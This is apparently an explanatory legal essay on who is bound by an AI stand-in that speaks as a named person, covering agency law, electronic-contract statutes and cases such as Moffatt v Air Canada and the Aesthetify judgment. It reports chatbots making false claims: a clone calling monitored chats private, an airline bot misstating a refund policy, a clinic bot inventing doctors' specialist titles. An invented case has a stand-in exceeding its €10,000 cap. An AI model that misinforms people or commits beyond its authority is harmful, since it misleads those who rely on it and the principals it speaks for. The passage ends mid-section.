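# Who is bound when an AI stand-in speaks for a specific person

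## What an AI stand-in is and what it means to be bound

An AI stand-in is an AI system presented as speaking for a specific real person. It may use any or all of that person's name, voice, face and writing style. Companies and reporters also call it a clone, an avatar, a double or a digital twin. Its link to one individual sets it apart from an ordinary company chatbot. A customer who types a question into a shop's help window expects an answer from the shop. If the same customer rings a hotline and hears the founder's voice, they have some reason to think that the founder stands behind the reply.

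Up to three parties are involved in deploying such a system. The named person is the one whose name, voice, face or manner it uses. The deploying organisation is the firm or public body that presents it to others, and the vendor is the company that supplies the software.

Whether an AI system is a stand-in depends more on how people present it than on how they built it. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, which issues digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, trained an AI system on his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal messages. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), it began as a writing assistant. At that stage, Allaire could read each draft and decide what to do with it. The system became a stand-in when he opened it to Circle's staff of more than 1,000 as a way to have a dialogue with him. Meta was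 planning one system of each kind for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) reports that the company was working on a "CEO agent" to fetch information for him, which would not be a stand-in, and separately on an animated character that would be one, because it would talk to employees in his place.

### Three grades of stand-in

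Stand-ins differ most in how much they can say without a person checking it first. A scripted stand-in reads out words somebody has approved. An answering stand-in composes its own replies during the conversation. A deciding stand-in also approves requests, gives instructions or agrees to terms.

The Swiss bank UBS has a well-documented scripted version, which Swissinfo's *UBS deploys AI analyst clones* describes. An analyst who opts in goes to a studio, where the video company Synthesia captures the analyst's likeness and voice. A language model (software that generates text) can then turn one of the analyst's research reports into a script. The analyst can review the script before the software makes it into a video, and must approve the video before it goes to clients. A line at the bottom of the screen tells viewers that AI created the content. UBS wanted to make more videos than its studio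 could film, which was about 1,000 a year against some 50,000 written documents. It aimed for about 5,000 avatar videos annually. Prakash (2025) reported in *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* that many clients were asking for them by May 2025. Celent's *AI Powered Analyst* (2026), a one-page account with UBS as its source, still lists short videos among the bank's research products but gives no count of avatars. It also records that UBS piloted a research chatbot in late 2025, which would be a stand-in only if it spoke as a particular analyst.

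Chief executives have used scripted stand-ins to present financial results. Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments company Klarna did so with an avatar that introduced itself as AI, and Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank had a clone deliver his prepared remarks on an earnings call (Burleigh, 2026, *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone*). Eric Yuan, who runs the video-meeting company Zoom, sent his double for part of a call and then took the analysts' questions in person, according to Quartz. That is about where a careful lawyer would set the limit for scripted stand-ins, because a person can check a prepared statement in advance but not an answer to a question that hasn't been asked yet.

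Even a scripted stand-in can say things that the person who approved the script could not fully check. At the storage company Wasabi, a marketing executive used her avatar to address a sales team in Tokyo in Japanese. A speaker who cannot read the language can approve the English text but has to trust the translation.

Allaire's "skill", as he calls it, belongs to the answering grade. According to the latest account, from June 2026, everyone at Circle could use it, and Allaire described staff trying their ideas on it before bringing them to him. HR Grapevine's *Clone wars* reports that Uber employees similarly rehearse presentations with a "Dara AI" before facing the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.

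Harvard Business School sells access to AI versions of its professors through Foundry, an eight-week online course for people starting companies that opened in April 2026. Participants can bring the AI professors into a group chat for advice, or practise a pitch on video avatars that look like the professors and ask follow-up questions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep* that Foundry had seven cloned professors and senior lecturers and 760 participants by late August. The faculty members volunteered, sat for interviews and recordings, and gave feedback on the results. David Joyner, a Georgia Tech professor who has his own avatar, told Osmonbekov that this collaboration matters because a university that builds such a tool from existing material alone has no real way to know whether it represents the person.

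The Zuckerberg character would also be an answering stand-in, but it does not appear to have launched. In the April 2026 account, unnamed sources described an early-stage effort to train a character on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy, so that it could talk with employees and give them feedback. A month later, HR Grapevine still described it as an avatar that Meta was building.

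Other stand-ins that answer questions talk to the public. Klarna runs a telephone line on which customers talk to an AI version of Siemiatkowski. Callers can report problems and suggest improvements, and the avatar can answer questions about the company's vision, according to FStech's *Klarna launches AI-powered hotline featuring CEO avatar*. Lenny Rachitsky, whose product management newsletter has more than 1.2 million subscribers, sends people who want advice to "Lennybot", which has about 100 conversations a day. Greg Buzek, who heads a retail advisory firm, charges US$30 a month for a chatbot version of himself.

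Nobody approves these replies one by one, and some of them are wrong. A reporter for Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) tried the clone of Dara Ladjevardian, whose company, Delphi, sells the software behind Lennybot and many other clones. She asked whether Ladjevardian could see their chat, and the clone replied that it was entirely private. Ladjevardian then told her that he could read the chats and that the clone's answer was probably due to a "bug". Nothing came of the error, but people act on what they are told about who can read their conversations.

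Stand-ins that make decisions are harder to find, and the evidence for them is thin. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, one executive said he had spent five weeks building guardrails into his own twin. He described such twins as having access to systems, "decision rights" and a requirement to escalate matters above a set threshold. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes a technology chief named Bukhari whose clone gives advice and makes decisions, while he reviews any above a certain level of importance. Both accounts come from the people who built the twins and have reason to like them, and neither shows a twin closing a deal with an outsider. Academic work is mostly even further from real use. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 23 managers and workers explore invented scenarios about software that does a manager's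 job.

The deciding grade already matters, though, because the grades describe what a builder intends, and a system that can answer any question can also produce the word "approved". Suppose an employee asks a chief executive's chatbot whether to go ahead with a project and reads "yes, do it". The builder may have wanted a sounding board, but the employee has what looks like an instruction from the top of the company. David Sandström, Klarna's marketing chief, had an AI version of himself made for staff who were angry about budget cuts, designed to stay agreeable and apologetic while they complained. That is harmless as long as they only complain, but if one of them asks for the budget back, a system designed to be agreeable might say yes.

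Labels do not remove the difficulty either. UBS labels its videos, and nobody at Circle is likely to mistake the Allaire skill for Allaire. When Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his AI double, they wanted him instead. But people who know they are dealing with a machine can still believe it has permission to speak for someone, and for most of the law that follows, that belief is what matters.

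### Principals, agents and third parties

Businesses act through other people, and the law that deals with this is called agency. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf someone acts. The agent is the person who acts for the principal and under the principal's control. The third party is the outsider who deals with the agent. When a purchasing manager orders steel for a factory, the company that owns the factory is the principal, the manager is the agent and the steel merchant is the third party. Normally the contract is between the company and the merchant, and the manager is not a party to it.

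The agent's words can bind the principal in three ways. Actual authority is the power to bind that comes from what the principal told or showed the agent. Apparent authority is the power to bind that comes from what the principal led the third party to reasonably believe. Ratification is the principal's later approval of an act the agent did without authority.

Actual and apparent authority can differ. A company may privately tell its manager to buy nothing above €5,000 while still introducing him to merchants as the man who buys its steel. The private limit reduces his actual authority, but it doesn't affect what a merchant reasonably believes unless the merchant hears of it.

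The software industry uses "agent" or "AI agent" for a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent in agency law is a person, so a stand-in does not become a legal agent because its vendor calls it one.

### Four senses of "bound"

People who ask whether a stand-in's words are binding may have any of four consequences in mind.

A court can hold a person or firm to a contract, which means they must do what it requires or pay the other side what the broken promise was worth.

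A court can also make someone pay for a loss that the stand-in's words caused, even if there was no promise to enforce. One common ground is negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for loss caused by a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. The two kinds of claim can lead to different sums. Suppose a stand-in offers a machine for €100 that costs €130 elsewhere, and a buyer spends €5 on a van to collect it before the seller refuses to hand it over. The buyer has lost a bargain worth €30 if the deal is enforceable, but would normally get back just the €5 if they can claim only for relying on a careless statement.

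Public authorities, such as regulators and courts, can also fine a firm or order it to stop a practice, often without any customer having to show a loss first.

The last sense of "bound" applies inside an organisation. An employer can hold an employee responsible for what happened, with consequences ranging from an uncomfortable meeting to dismissal. Employment law limits what the employer may do, but most such matters never reach a court. For employees who followed a stand-in's instruction, this may be the only sense that matters to them.

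The consequences can fall on different parties. A firm may have to honour a contract with a supplier and then discipline the employee whose carelessness led to it. Or it may escape the contract but still have to pay for a misleading statement made during the negotiations.

### Who might have to answer

The party bound could be the named person, the deploying organisation, the vendor or nobody. In Circle's case, Allaire is the named person and Circle is the deploying organisation. The vendor is Anthropic, because Allaire built the skill on its AI model, Claude.

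In other cases, one party fills two of these roles. Rachitsky lends Lennybot his name and also offers it to the public, with Delphi as the vendor. Meta would be both the deploying organisation and the vendor for the Zuckerberg character. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) raises the prospect of a candidate sending an AI twin to a first interview. There may be no organisation behind that twin, so the employer, as the third party, might have only the candidate to turn to.

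It is also possible that nobody is bound, in which case the customer, supplier or employee who relied on what the stand-in said bears the loss.

### The case of Ana Brandt

An invented case makes it easier to compare the legal routes. Ana Brandt is purchasing director of a manufacturing firm, which allows her to sign orders of up to €50,000. The firm also runs an AI stand-in for her on software from an outside vendor. The stand-in's instructions, which suppliers and staff cannot see, limit it to orders of up to €10,000. The firm has told suppliers and staff to ask the stand-in anything they would ask Ana.

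The stand-in then does three things, and Ana takes no part in any of them.

- (a) It agrees to a supplier's order worth €38,000. Ana could have signed the order herself, but the sum is nearly four times the stand-in's cap.
- (b) It tells Tomas, who reports to Ana, to cancel a contract with another company. Tomas cancels it, and the firm has to pay a penalty of €12,000.
- (c) It misstates the firm's payment terms to a second supplier, which plans around the wrong terms and loses €3,000.

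The first supplier wants its order honoured. The second has no order to enforce and wants its €3,000 back. Tomas has lost no money, but somebody at the firm will ask him why he cancelled that contract, and he can only say that he thought the instruction came from Ana.

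## How a machine's words become a person's words in law

Ana Brandt's stand-in accepted an order, told Tomas to cancel a contract and gave a supplier the wrong payment terms. Ana wrote none of those messages, and nobody can sue the software that did. Before a court can hold anyone responsible for the messages, it has to treat them as the words of some person or firm, a step lawyers call attribution.

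Attribution determines whose contract or statement the court is considering, but not whether there was a contract or whether the statement was careless. Lawyers can attribute words to a person in several ways, and in Ana's case those ways do not all identify the same person.

### Why software is not an agent in law

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the leading American summary of agency law, an AI stand-in is not the firm's agent. An agent, such as a purchasing manager who orders steel for a factory, must agree to act for the principal. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Restatement in 2006. It is not a statute, but US courts often follow it.

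Software is not a person and cannot agree to anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that people build and launch a program, but the program never consents. It also cannot owe an agent's duties. A human agent must be loyal and careful, follow lawful instructions and pass on what the principal would want to know, and may have to pay for the damage if they fail. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) argues that this threat cannot work on software because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

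Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are "at present" merely "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same consequences as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

The words "at present" leave a little room for the law to change. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) notes that the comment cites only one supporting article, from 2000, and omits earlier scholarship that took the opposite view. That article described a machine that simply responds to its programming, a description Kolt considers out of date. He is right about the technology, but even a program that bargains well has no money to pay damages and no capacity to accept a duty.

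A legislature could change this by making software a legal person. Seng and Tan (2021) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* that people have argued for this as software has grown more sophisticated. The change could leave the two suppliers worse off, because Ana's firm could point to a stand-in that is legally responsible but has no money. Desai and Riedl warn of this kind of liability shield, and Air Canada unsuccessfully tried something similar when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

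An AI system doesn't have to be a legal person for the law to attribute its words to someone. The law firm Jones Walker summarises work by the scholars Gervais and Nay, who separate whether a system is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. In their words, attribution "can operate without status".

Outsiders lose a possible source of compensation when there is no agent. A third party who believed a human agent's claim to authority he didn't have can usually recover compensation from him. If a court decided that Ana's firm was not bound by the €38,000 order, the supplier would have no agent to claim against.

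### The tool view

If a stand-in is not an agent, the simplest alternative is to treat it as equipment. A firm that orders steel by fax is bound by the order, and the fax machine needs no authority of its own. Courts took this approach to computers early on. In State Farm v Bockhorst (1972), an American insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy after he had an accident. The insurer blamed the computer, but the federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that a computer does only what people have set it up to do.

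On the tool view, all three of the stand-in's messages come from Ana's firm, which runs the system for its own business, and not from Ana, who took no part. The view also covers messages unrelated to forming a contract, such as the wrong payment terms and the instruction to Tomas.

Treating the stand-in as a tool can be harsher on the firm than agency law would be. If a human assistant had accepted the order despite a private limit, the firm could at least argue that the assistant lacked authority. That argument makes little sense for a tool such as a fax machine, so the stand-in's €10,000 cap would be just a setting that failed to work.

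There are good reasons for this harshness. The firm chose the system, wrote its instructions and benefits from it, while the supplier could not see the cap. But the reasoning in Bockhorst is harder to apply to a language model, because no one at the firm specified the answer it gave. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "errant tool problem". One of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 for a user who wanted eggs but had not decided to pay that price.

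This gap between what the user wanted and what the machine did matters less for ordinary contracts than it might seem, because courts generally decide whether there was an agreement by what the words would have meant to a reasonable recipient, whatever the sender privately intended. A supplier who reads "we accept" on the channel the firm told it to use has good reason to think the firm accepts. The tool view is harder to apply when a legal rule depends on what somebody actually knew.

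### Statutes on electronic contracts

Around 2000, legislatures addressed one part of the problem, the worry that a contract might fail because no human had taken part on one side. The main American response is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 14 of UETA contains three rules, which appear in Minnesota Statutes (2025) as section 325L.14. Two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and an individual can also form one, for instance when the individual takes an action they are free to refuse and know will cause the program to complete the deal. The law that otherwise applies to the contract determines its terms. UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent",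 but the official commentary describes it as a tool of the person who uses it.

Under a law like this, Ana's firm could not escape the €38,000 order just by showing that no human there had seen it. But section 14 only removes that objection, so the supplier would still have to show that the stand-in's acceptance counted as the firm's.

To show that an order was a person's act, a supplier would turn to the attribution rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). As Consumer Reports explains in *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which a party can prove in any manner. According to the official commentary, for example, an order is a person's act if an employee with authority types that person's name on an emailed purchase order, or if the person's computer automatically orders goods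 when stock runs low and puts the person's name on the order.

The commentary's automatic order is close to Ana's case, except that the person whose computer sends the order is also the person named on it. With a stand-in, the firm's computer sends a message with Ana's name on it. The rule easily applies to the firm, but it applies to Ana only if someone can show that the message was also her act.

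The federal E-SIGN statute is no clearer. It protects contracts made through electronic agents as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents for the web, points out that the statute doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. Congress left that to the existing common law.

These statutes apply to AI agents that buy things, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes in *From Chatbot to Checkout*, but their rules on mistakes give little help to a firm that deploys one. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo certain errors made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct them. It doesn't protect a firm from its own program's errors.

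In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it wrote with newer systems in mind. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the text covers international contracts that use AI as well as deals between machines. A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, so for now it is mainly useful as a guide to where the law may go.

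UNCITRAL defines an automated system as one that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene, including systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner". That wording covers language models, which can give different answers to the same question. The concern behind it, according to a UNCITRAL working paper, is that an autonomous system's output may be difficult to trace to the will of any particular party.

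The drafters made attribution depend on use. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising result does not by itself change that. Under Article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

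This fits the €38,000 order better than UETA does. Article 7 would attribute the order to the firm, and the firm would have to show that it falls within Article 8. That looks difficult, because the supplier did not know about the cap and Ana could have approved the sum herself. The firm would have a stronger case under Article 8 if the order were for €38 million.

Firms that deal with each other regularly, such as Ana's firm and its suppliers, can write their own terms without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

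### A signature by another's hand

Under a much older rule, the law can treat a signature as yours if someone else writes your name on a document at your direction. The person who writes it is only an instrument, which lawyers call an amanuensis. England's Wills Act of 1837 applies this idea to people who cannot sign their own wills, allowing someone else to sign for them in their presence and by their direction.

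The rule applies only if the person actually gave the direction, and courts examine this closely. In Estate of Stephens (2002), the Supreme Court of California applied it to a deed on which a daughter had written her father's name. Because she stood to gain from the deed, the court presumed the signature invalid unless the evidence showed otherwise.

The rule also does not let a person hand over the decision itself. In 2005, US Justice Department lawyers advised that a president could sign a bill by telling an aide to affix his signature, including with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. They said the president still had to make the decision to approve the bill himself.

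This rule works well for stand-ins that deliver a script. When a UBS analyst approves a finished video, the words are the analyst's for much the same reason that a dictated letter belongs to the person who dictated it. The rule fits poorly when the stand-in composes its own answers. If Ana directed a system to send a particular acceptance to a particular supplier, the acceptance would be hers. But if she gave it general permission to answer suppliers in her name, she would be closer to delegating the decision, and the rule would give a supplier little help in holding her personally bound.

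### Whose state of mind counts

Under contract law, whether a deal is binding sometimes depends on what a party was thinking. Suppose a seller types €100 instead of €1,000, and the buyer notices the mistake and says nothing. In many legal systems, the buyer cannot hold the seller to that price. But if two programs made the deal, there may have been no person who could notice the mistake.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software written largely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when it had too few orders to work out a market price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update part of its own system, which left few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software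 then automatically closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether from B2C2 at the fallback price, about 250 times the going rate.

Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority of the judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known or foreseen between writing the program and the moment of the trades. They asked whether he had realised that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept that price, and whether he had meant to profit from it. The evidence did not show that he had, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

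Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered the error obvious.

Looking to the programmer's knowledge works when a programmer has chosen the price. Boonen typed the number 10 into his code and could explain why. A language model contains no such line of code. The vendor's engineers may never have heard of Ana's firm, and the staff who wrote the stand-in's instructions were not thinking about this order, so a court looking for the programmer's knowledge would often find none. Mance's question would be easier to answer because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the deal. However, the Singapore court did not adopt it, and courts elsewhere are free to ignore both approaches.

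In many cases only one side is a machine, which makes the problem easier. Suppose Ana's stand-in had agreed to pay €38,000 for parts worth €380. If a salesperson took the order, a court could ask what the salesperson realised. The court would need something like the Quoine test only if the supplier had also automated its side.

### The dispute over agency law

Scholars disagree about how much of agency law to borrow for AI agents, though few think today's software is an agent in the legal sense. Kolt says the apparent consensus is that it is not. He uses agency law as an "analytic lens" to describe what can go wrong when people delegate work. For example, instructions are never complete, so anyone who carries them out has to interpret them. Ana's stand-in has been told to help suppliers and to stay below €10,000, and it has to act on both instructions in the middle of a conversation.

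Kolt also gives a strong reason not to apply agency law wholesale. An employer's liability for harm done by an agent depends partly on how much control the employer has. If a court applied that test to software, a firm could reduce its liability by supervising its stand-in less. Kolt would put more weight on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He does think one agency rule is worth adapting, which makes a principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. That rule would suit the supplier who lost €3,000, who could ask how the firm had tested the stand-in's answers on payment terms.

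Some writers want to apply agency rules more fully as software becomes more autonomous. Kolt reports that the legal scholar Simon Chesterman disagrees and argues that this is when agency law stops being useful. A principal is not responsible for acts outside an agent's authority, so the more a system strays from its instructions, the more easily its user escapes responsibility. Chesterman's objection is serious, but apparent authority answers part of it, because it can bind a principal even when the agent disobeyed.

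Desai and Riedl would use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They criticise an earlier version of Kolt's article for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties whom agency law also protects. That criticism matters for stand-ins because their purpose is to talk to other people. Desai and Riedl's remedy relies heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. A shopping agent, for example, cannot complete a purchase if the shop's system rejects its request.

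A spending limit built into the ordering system works better for shopping agents than for stand-ins. The system could reject any purchase above €10,000, whatever the stand-in had said. But the stand-in can commit the firm by writing "we accept" to a supplier, without approval from any purchasing system. Blocking the order might then make matters worse, because the supplier would start work on an order that the firm's system had never recorded.

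Cheong and colleagues are more sceptical. An earlier, anonymous version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, warns that the analogy "invites misplaced reliance", because consumers may assume that an AI agent owes them the loyalty of a human one. An AI agent owes them no such loyalty, and several parties shape its behaviour. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and the user types a request.

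The same version suggests looking for the legal agent among the companies involved. If a literary agency uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers, the agency is the author's agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly argues that a company providing an AI agent for shopping could be the customer's agent in law. The advantage of this approach is that a company can consent and pay. It doesn't help much with Ana's stand-in, because her firm was buying for itself, not as anyone's agent.

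The warning about reliance is sound for people who use their own AI agent. For outsiders, though, relying on the agent can strengthen their legal position, because agency law protects reasonable reliance. Ana's firm told its suppliers to ask the stand-in anything they would ask her, so the firm is poorly placed to object that they relied on its answers.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks that agency law is worth keeping but that it overlooks developers, who continue to influence an AI agent while it is supposedly acting for its user. The user can see little of this influence. Lee calls these developers "shadow principals". Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the phrase a few months earlier for a wider group that included platforms and advertisers.

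Lee's point is persuasive within the firm. A vendor's update could make Ana's stand-in more likely to agree, and nobody at the firm might notice until an order arrived. The point is less persuasive as a reason to change what the supplier can claim. The supplier dealt with Ana's firm and may not know who the vendor is, so requiring it to find out which company shaped the answer would leave it worse off. The firm has a contract with the vendor and can argue separately about the vendor's share of the blame.

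### When the machine imitates one person

There is little doubt that an ordinary company chatbot's words count as the company's, since the tool view and the electronic-contract statutes both support that conclusion. A stand-in puts a person's name on the message, so its words could count as either the company's or that person's.

This does not usually make the named person a party. Ana would not owe the supplier €38,000 if she had signed the order herself as purchasing director, so an imitation of her should not bind her either. She is at greater risk if the stand-in appears to speak for her personally, for instance by promising that she will guarantee a payment herself. The supplier would then need some act of hers to connect her to the promise, and the firm's decision to run the software would not be enough.

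Imitating a specific person also changes what outsiders believe the machine has authority to do. Few suppliers would expect a general help window to approve a €38,000 order, but they know that a purchasing director can. By choosing to use her name, the firm also links the stand-in to her position. Treating the stand-in purely as a tool therefore seems too simple, since a tool such as a fax machine doesn't appear to hold anyone's position. Agency law's questions about what the firm led people to believe are useful here, even though the stand-in is not an agent.

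Finally, people may assume that a stand-in knows what the real person knows, and that the real person will hear what they tell it. Suppose a supplier warns the stand-in that a delivery will be late. Under section 15 of UETA, an electronic message can count as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual is aware of it. The firm may have received the warning while Ana knows nothing about it. The supplier might have called Ana if it had typed the warning into a general help window, but it may not call now because it thinks it has already told her.

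## What courts have decided about chatbot statements

Ana Brandt's stand-in gave a supplier the wrong payment terms, and the supplier lost €3,000 by planning around them. On the tool view, the stand-in's statement counts as the firm's. But the supplier can recover its money only if a legal rule makes firms pay for false statements and the facts fit that rule.

The leading decisions all concern ordinary chatbots or AI search summaries, not stand-ins. They come from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, three German courts and a Chinese internet court. Claimants won three of the five cases.

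### Compensation for a wrong answer

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued.

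The chatbot's reply was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket out that day and another back five days later, then applied for the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not take.

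Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term negligent misrepresentation. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, recognised the claim as one. A claimant has to prove five things:

- The other side owed the claimant a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It was careless in making the statement.
- The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
- The claimant lost something as a result.

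Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of their ordinary relationship as company and customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the airline considered the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He decided that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

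Rivers's reasoning on carelessness is brief. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one of its web pages more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. It had also told him nothing about what sort of chatbot it was, so the decision does not show whether a language model wrote the answer. Rivers had no testing records to examine. A company that could show careful testing would at least make carelessness harder for the claimant to prove.

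Rivers set the damages at 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights should have cost at the bereavement fare. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that this fare was about $380 each way, and the airline offered no other figure. Rivers added taxes and charges and concluded that the flights should have cost $979.48. By his count, Moffatt had paid $1,630.36. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02.

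Rivers made two small arithmetic errors, and Moffatt should have received $20 more. The ticket prices Rivers lists add up to $1,640.36, and his figures for the cheaper outward flight add up to $464.23, not $474.23.

Rivers set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. This was not a contract claim, and he did not find that the chatbot had made an offer that Moffatt accepted. Here the award came to the same sum as honouring the chatbot's answer, presumably because a correct answer would have led Moffatt to ask for the lower fare before flying. In many cases the two sums differ widely, as they would for the buyer who hired a van to collect the €100 machine.

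The only contract argument in *Moffatt* was the airline's defence, which relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage. The airline did not give Rivers the text of those terms, so he held that it had not proved the defence. The decision therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted term could protect a company from its chatbot's mistakes.

The decision has become much more famous than its legal rank would suggest. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. No higher court has reviewed it, since Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental development of older law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools, which seems about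 right.

Lawyers in other countries still use *Moffatt* as a guide. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case on an AI chatbot as of October 2026. They thought the reasoning in *Moffatt* could plausibly appeal to judges there because South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation.

### The false specialists

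A German court has since looked much more closely at the link between a company and its chatbot. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick und Dr. Nick". Neither had completed specialist training. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It replied that they were and offered to book an appointment. In answer to two further questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments, but neither title exists.

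The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. A week after the exchange, it wrote to Aesthetify demanding €260 in costs and a formal promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and added a filter to remove the word from replies. It conceded that the answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign the promise or pay.

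The association sued for an injunction. German unfair competition law bans misleading commercial conduct, including false claims about a business's qualifications, if it could lead customers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, and no human decided what any particular reply would say. An outside firm had built the system using only the clinic's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false titles.

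On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this (case I-4 UKl 3/25). It held that conduct includes the use of technical means, and that Aesthetify used the chatbot as such a means to communicate with potential patients and had enough control over it. The judges' best evidence of control was that Aesthetify had stopped the false answers without difficulty as soon as it tried.

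The judges also had a precedent from 2021, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the output of an online contract generator as the act of the company behind it, even though no employee helped prepare the individual documents. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the generator assembled passages written by people, while the chatbot perhaps did not. They thought the difference unimportant because both systems handled each request without a human decision, and people had decided to deploy both.

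Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that this made the false titles Aesthetify's own breach. The company could not defend itself by saying it had taken reasonable care to supervise somebody else, because the chatbot was not a separate party.

The argument from the repair has a weakness, because blocking a known error is much easier than predicting it. The court partly addressed this by adding that, even if Aesthetify were liable only for errors it should have prevented, it should have prevented these. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the clinic had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors. It should have expected the question and the risk of an invented answer. The questions in this case were neutral, so the court did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a loaded question.

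Aesthetify lost completely and must pay the €260. The order binds the company, which faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and a court could also have its managing directors detained. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. By early December, no published source showed that Aesthetify had appealed or that the Federal Court had ruled.

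### Whose statement is a search summary?

Aesthetify's chatbot was answering questions about Aesthetify itself. But when an AI system summarises other people's writing, its operator can argue that the statement is those people's. Two German regional courts considered that argument within a week of each other and reached opposite results.

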